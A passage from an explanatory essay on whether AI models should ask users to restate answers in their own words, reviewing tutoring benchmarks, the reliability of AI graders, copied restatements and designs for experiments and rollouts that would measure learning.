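The imaginary users had also asked the assistant not to tell them the answer. A low score therefore partly reflects a failure to follow instructions, and an assistant that never answered anyone directly could score very well. An assistant that answered and then asked for a restatement could get at most 3 out of 10. That limit is fair to a student who wanted hints, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether an assistant asks for restatements sensibly.

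People also disagree about what good behaviour looks like here. When 468 people marked some of the replies for all six behaviours, a typical person's marks had an agreement of 0.32 with the average of the others, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's marks were closer to the people's average, at 0.58.

Tutoring benchmarks measure how an assistant teaches. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) had models write the teacher's next message in maths tutoring conversations and used a reward model to compare it with what the real teacher had written. The reward model scored GPT-4o's message higher 50% of the time when GPT-4o was given a simple instruction and 82% of the time when it was given detailed advice on teaching. In longer conversations, these figures fell to 46% and 70%.

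Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between a model's skill at solving problems and its skill at teaching. Their results support this only weakly, because LearnLM 1.5 Pro solved the most problems (94%) and also tied for the best teaching score when given the simple instruction. Much of the apparent trade-off comes from one model specialised in maths, which solved 88% of the problems but almost never wrote a better message than the teacher.

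Another part of the benchmark is more relevant to restatements, because an assistant has to find the mistake in a restatement before it can correct it. Models had to find the first mistake in a student's solution, and GPT-4o scored only 37% and LearnLM 57%.

*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that scores maths tutors' replies against six teaching principles. But all these benchmarks mostly put the assistant in a lesson, so they don't test whether it can refrain from quizzing users who don't want one. A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user wants to learn, and report how often the assistant asks for a restatement in each case.

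Both rates matter, for the same reason as in the screening example. Suppose a restatement request is appropriate in 10% of conversations, and an assistant makes one in 80% of those and in 10% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it makes 80 appropriate requests and 90 inappropriate ones. More than half of its requests are inappropriate, even though both rates seem good.

### How well can an AI system grade a restatement?

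Programming teachers have worked on a similar problem for years. They show students some code and ask them to explain in plain English what it does. A good answer gives the purpose of the code, while a weak one goes through it line by line. Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here, *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

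*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) had GPT-4 write new code from each student's explanation of a piece of code, then tested whether the new code did the same thing as the original. On 6,380 exam answers, this method agreed with human graders moderately well (κ = 0.58). When they disagreed, the method was usually more lenient. For example, some students described a function as adding up a list of numbers and dividing by the length of the list. Human graders wanted them to say that it finds the average, but GPT-4 could write working code without that word. An assistant that only checked whether a restatement was enough to rebuild its answer would have the same weakness, and it would give full marks to a user who copied the answer word for word.

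Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, tried to separate line-by-line explanations of code from those that give its purpose. They had GPT-4o match each part of an explanation to the lines of code it described, and classified the explanation as line by line if it split into several parts. This classification agreed with human labels on 81% of answers (κ = 0.61). Two researchers who independently labelled some of the answers agreed with each other more closely (κ ≥ 0.80). The method can't detect copying, because a user can copy one sentence that gives the purpose.

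Newer models can grade as well as people under good conditions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used the exams of 570 students on a computer vision course, each marked by two people. The two human marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best AI grader, a Gemini 3 model, differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points. This comparison gives the AI an advantage, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their errors, but the model also beat a single human grader in a fairer comparison.

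These graders had a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare each answer with. When Habibullah and colleagues withheld the solution from a cheaper Gemini model, its marks went from almost two points too low to more than three points too high. An assistant grading a restatement of an everyday answer usually has only its own answer to compare it with.

Telling an AI grader to be strict does not reliably stop it being lenient. A short instruction that included "Never give partial credit" made 14 of 17 open-weight models grade very badly, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. On a second exam, the same instruction improved seven models because they had been too generous. Adding a second AI grader may not help much either. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found that models agreed closely with one another about students'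 programs but much less with teachers. *CHiLLER* (2026) warns that AI graders can be confident when they are wrong, and proposes keeping a person involved.

A lenient grader probably does more harm than a harsh one. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Li and others, who deliberately made an automatic grader give some wrong marks. Students learned less when it passed their wrong answers, because they seldom questioned a mark in their favour. When it failed correct answers, only some students learned less.

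Allowing repeated attempts makes a lenient grader more likely to pass a user who doesn't understand the answer. If a grader wrongly passes 14% of poor explanations and its errors are independent, a user who submits three poor explanations without understanding any more has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.86³) of passing at least once. A company should therefore test its grader on restatements with known mistakes and report wrong passes separately from wrong failures.

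### Copied and AI-written restatements

Students often copy when they can. In *Open-Ended Questions Need Personalized Feedback*, Van Campenhout, Dittel and colleagues studied an electronic textbook that asked students to explain the difference between two terms. An AI system commented on each answer, and students could then try again. Some first typed "idk" or something equally empty, then gave a correct answer on the second try. Typically, more than 80% of that second answer matched the wording of the feedback. In courses that required the questions, these students usually took only about 15 seconds to submit it. The copying is clear even though the researchers relied on another AI model to decide which answers were correct and only spot-checked its decisions.

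An assistant can compare the wording of a restatement with that of its own answer. High overlap suggests copying if the user replied within a few seconds, though some overlap is inevitable because terms like "false positive" have few substitutes.

Comparing a restatement's wording with the original answer won't catch one written by another AI system, which can easily paraphrase. It helps to know whether the user typed the text or pasted it. In the gate experiment, Sankaranarayanan already had software that flagged hand-coders when they pasted more than 20 characters from elsewhere. A similar check on the explanation box could have revealed explanations copied from elsewhere. But people can retype what another assistant wrote, and someone who dictates their answer might look as if they pasted it. Users can get around a follow-up question too, by pasting it into the other assistant.

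A restatement that someone writes at home is weak evidence that they understand the answer. Researchers who need to be sure have to supervise at least a sample of people as they write.

### What can the person do later?

To tell whether asking for restatements works, people who were asked and people who weren't have to take the same unaided test, preferably at least a week later. Restatement scores can't provide this comparison because people who weren't asked don't have any. The test needs new problems, since a person can remember "about 9%" without knowing how it was calculated. One question could change the disease rate, and another could apply the same idea in a new setting, such as airport alarms that mostly go off for harmless passengers.

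To measure oversight, researchers can ask people to check AI-written answers, some of which contain planted errors. Researchers should count how many correct answers people reject as well as how many errors they catch, because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error. People should also predict their scores before the test, so that researchers can measure calibration. Researchers also need to record each person's total time, including time spent on restatements.

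All this is expensive, so a company might hope to judge learning from conversations it already has. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using two board games, Connect Four and Othello. People solved one puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, which would give them the best move if asked, and then played similar puzzles alone.

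Among 111 Othello players, those who explained their own thinking in more of their messages did better when playing alone (a rank correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the next move more often did worse (−0.22). The 139 Connect Four players showed a similar link between thinking aloud and later success. These links are too weak to judge an individual by, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in players' ranks.

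Othello players' success with an AI assistant was a misleading guide to their success without it. Those who often asked it for moves did better while they had help, but players who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). On average, players who had used the assistant did no better on unaided puzzles than 100 people who had never had it, yet they rated their performance on those puzzles higher than that group did.

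Li and colleagues didn't tell anyone to think aloud, so the players who did may simply have been more interested in the game. Skill, as tested before the assistant appeared, didn't explain the link, but those tests barely predicted how well anyone would play. The unaided puzzles also came immediately afterward, and the players were explaining their own plans rather than restating an answer.

A company could use such patterns to decide which conversations to study more closely, but training an assistant to increase them would be a mistake. Some players offered a guess mainly to have it checked, as in "Is a7 good?", and the assistant was much more likely to give the best move in reply to these messages than in reply to other kinds of thinking aloud. If users learned that they had to say something first, many would probably offer guesses for the same reason.

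### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet had people either restate an assistant's answer or spend the same time on it in another way, and then tested them a week later. An experiment with five groups could do this. Everyone would read the same six assistant answers, on subjects such as screening tests, a short program and a contract clause. The groups would differ in what they did after each answer.

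| Group | After reading each answer | What a comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Move on | – |
| Rereading | Reread it for three minutes | Extra time |
| Restating, answer visible | Restate it for three minutes | Using one's own words |
| Restating, answer hidden | Restate it from memory for three minutes | Recalling the answer |
| Restating with feedback | Restate it from memory for two minutes, then study feedback for one | Feedback |

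A week later, everyone would predict their score, solve new problems under supervision, and check new AI-written answers, half of which contain planted errors. Graders shouldn't know who was in which group.

One of the six original answers should also contain a harmless mistake. If people who restated that answer are more likely to believe the mistake a week later than people who reread the answer, restating has made the mistake more convincing. The researchers would correct the mistake after the final test.

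Suppose the main outcome is whether people solve a new screening problem, and that 50% can do so after rereading and 65% after restating. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. That makes about 170 people per group, or 850 in total. It is more than the 130 per group needed to detect the average benefit of self-explanation, partly because a single right-or-wrong result carries less information than a test score.

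An experiment with 26 people per group, like Sankaranarayanan's, would detect a rise from 50% to 65% only about one time in five. It could reliably detect only a much bigger rise, for example from 50% to 84%.

Even 850 people would be too few. The table contains four comparisons, and correcting for them raises the requirement to about 240 people per group. If a fifth of participants don't return for the test, the researchers need to recruit about 300 per group, or 1,500 altogether. If they can't afford that many, they should keep only the group that rereads the answer and the group that restates it from memory, because that comparison matters most.

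Some differences would still be too small to find. If restating from memory raised success from 50% to only 55%, detecting the improvement would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

### Learning from a randomised rollout

A company with millions of users could detect differences that small. It could pick a random half of the users who seem to want to learn, and for a month have the assistant invite only that half to restate answers in their own words. It should randomise users rather than conversations, because someone who has restated one answer may read the next more carefully.

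The company would then invite both halves to a short test a week later and compare everyone who takes it, including users who declined every offer. Counting those users keeps the comparison fair but makes the difference smaller. Suppose 30% of users accept an offer to restate, and restating raises their success rate on the test from 50% to 65%. The success rate for the whole group then rises only to 54.5%, and detecting that difference takes about 1,900 test-takers in each half. If one in ten invited users takes the test, the company must invite about 19,000 from each half.

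The offers could affect who takes the test, for example if annoyed users ignore the invitation. The company should check whether the two halves respond at the same rate and pay a random sample from each to take part. A rollout could also show which subjects people decline to restate, whether beginners gain more than experts, and how many people stop using the assistant.

Engagement, such as how many messages people send or how long they stay, doesn't show whether restatement helps users learn, though it would be much easier to measure. A restatement request adds a message and a few minutes even if the user learns nothing. A user who comes back less often may have understood something or given up, and engagement data can't distinguish the two.

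The electronic textbook is an example of how engagement can be misleading. In courses that required the questions, an average of about 56 students answered each question comparing two terms, versus three where they were optional. But when students in the courses that required the questions corrected a wrong answer, the new answer typically shared 64% of its wording with the feedback, versus 39% in the other courses. The courses differed in other ways, so the requirement may not have caused the extra copying.

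Satisfaction scores can be just as misleading. One of Li and colleagues' Othello players opened with "Where?!" and then sent "now?" four times. They narrowly won with help and strongly agreed that the assistant had understood what they wanted, but played poorly alone. Another player lost badly with help and called the assistant unhelpful, but tied for the best unaided score in the study. Li and colleagues chose these players as extreme examples, but the Harvard physics students also gave lower ratings to the sessions that taught them more. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because a company needs to know how many people are annoyed by its requests to restate answers.
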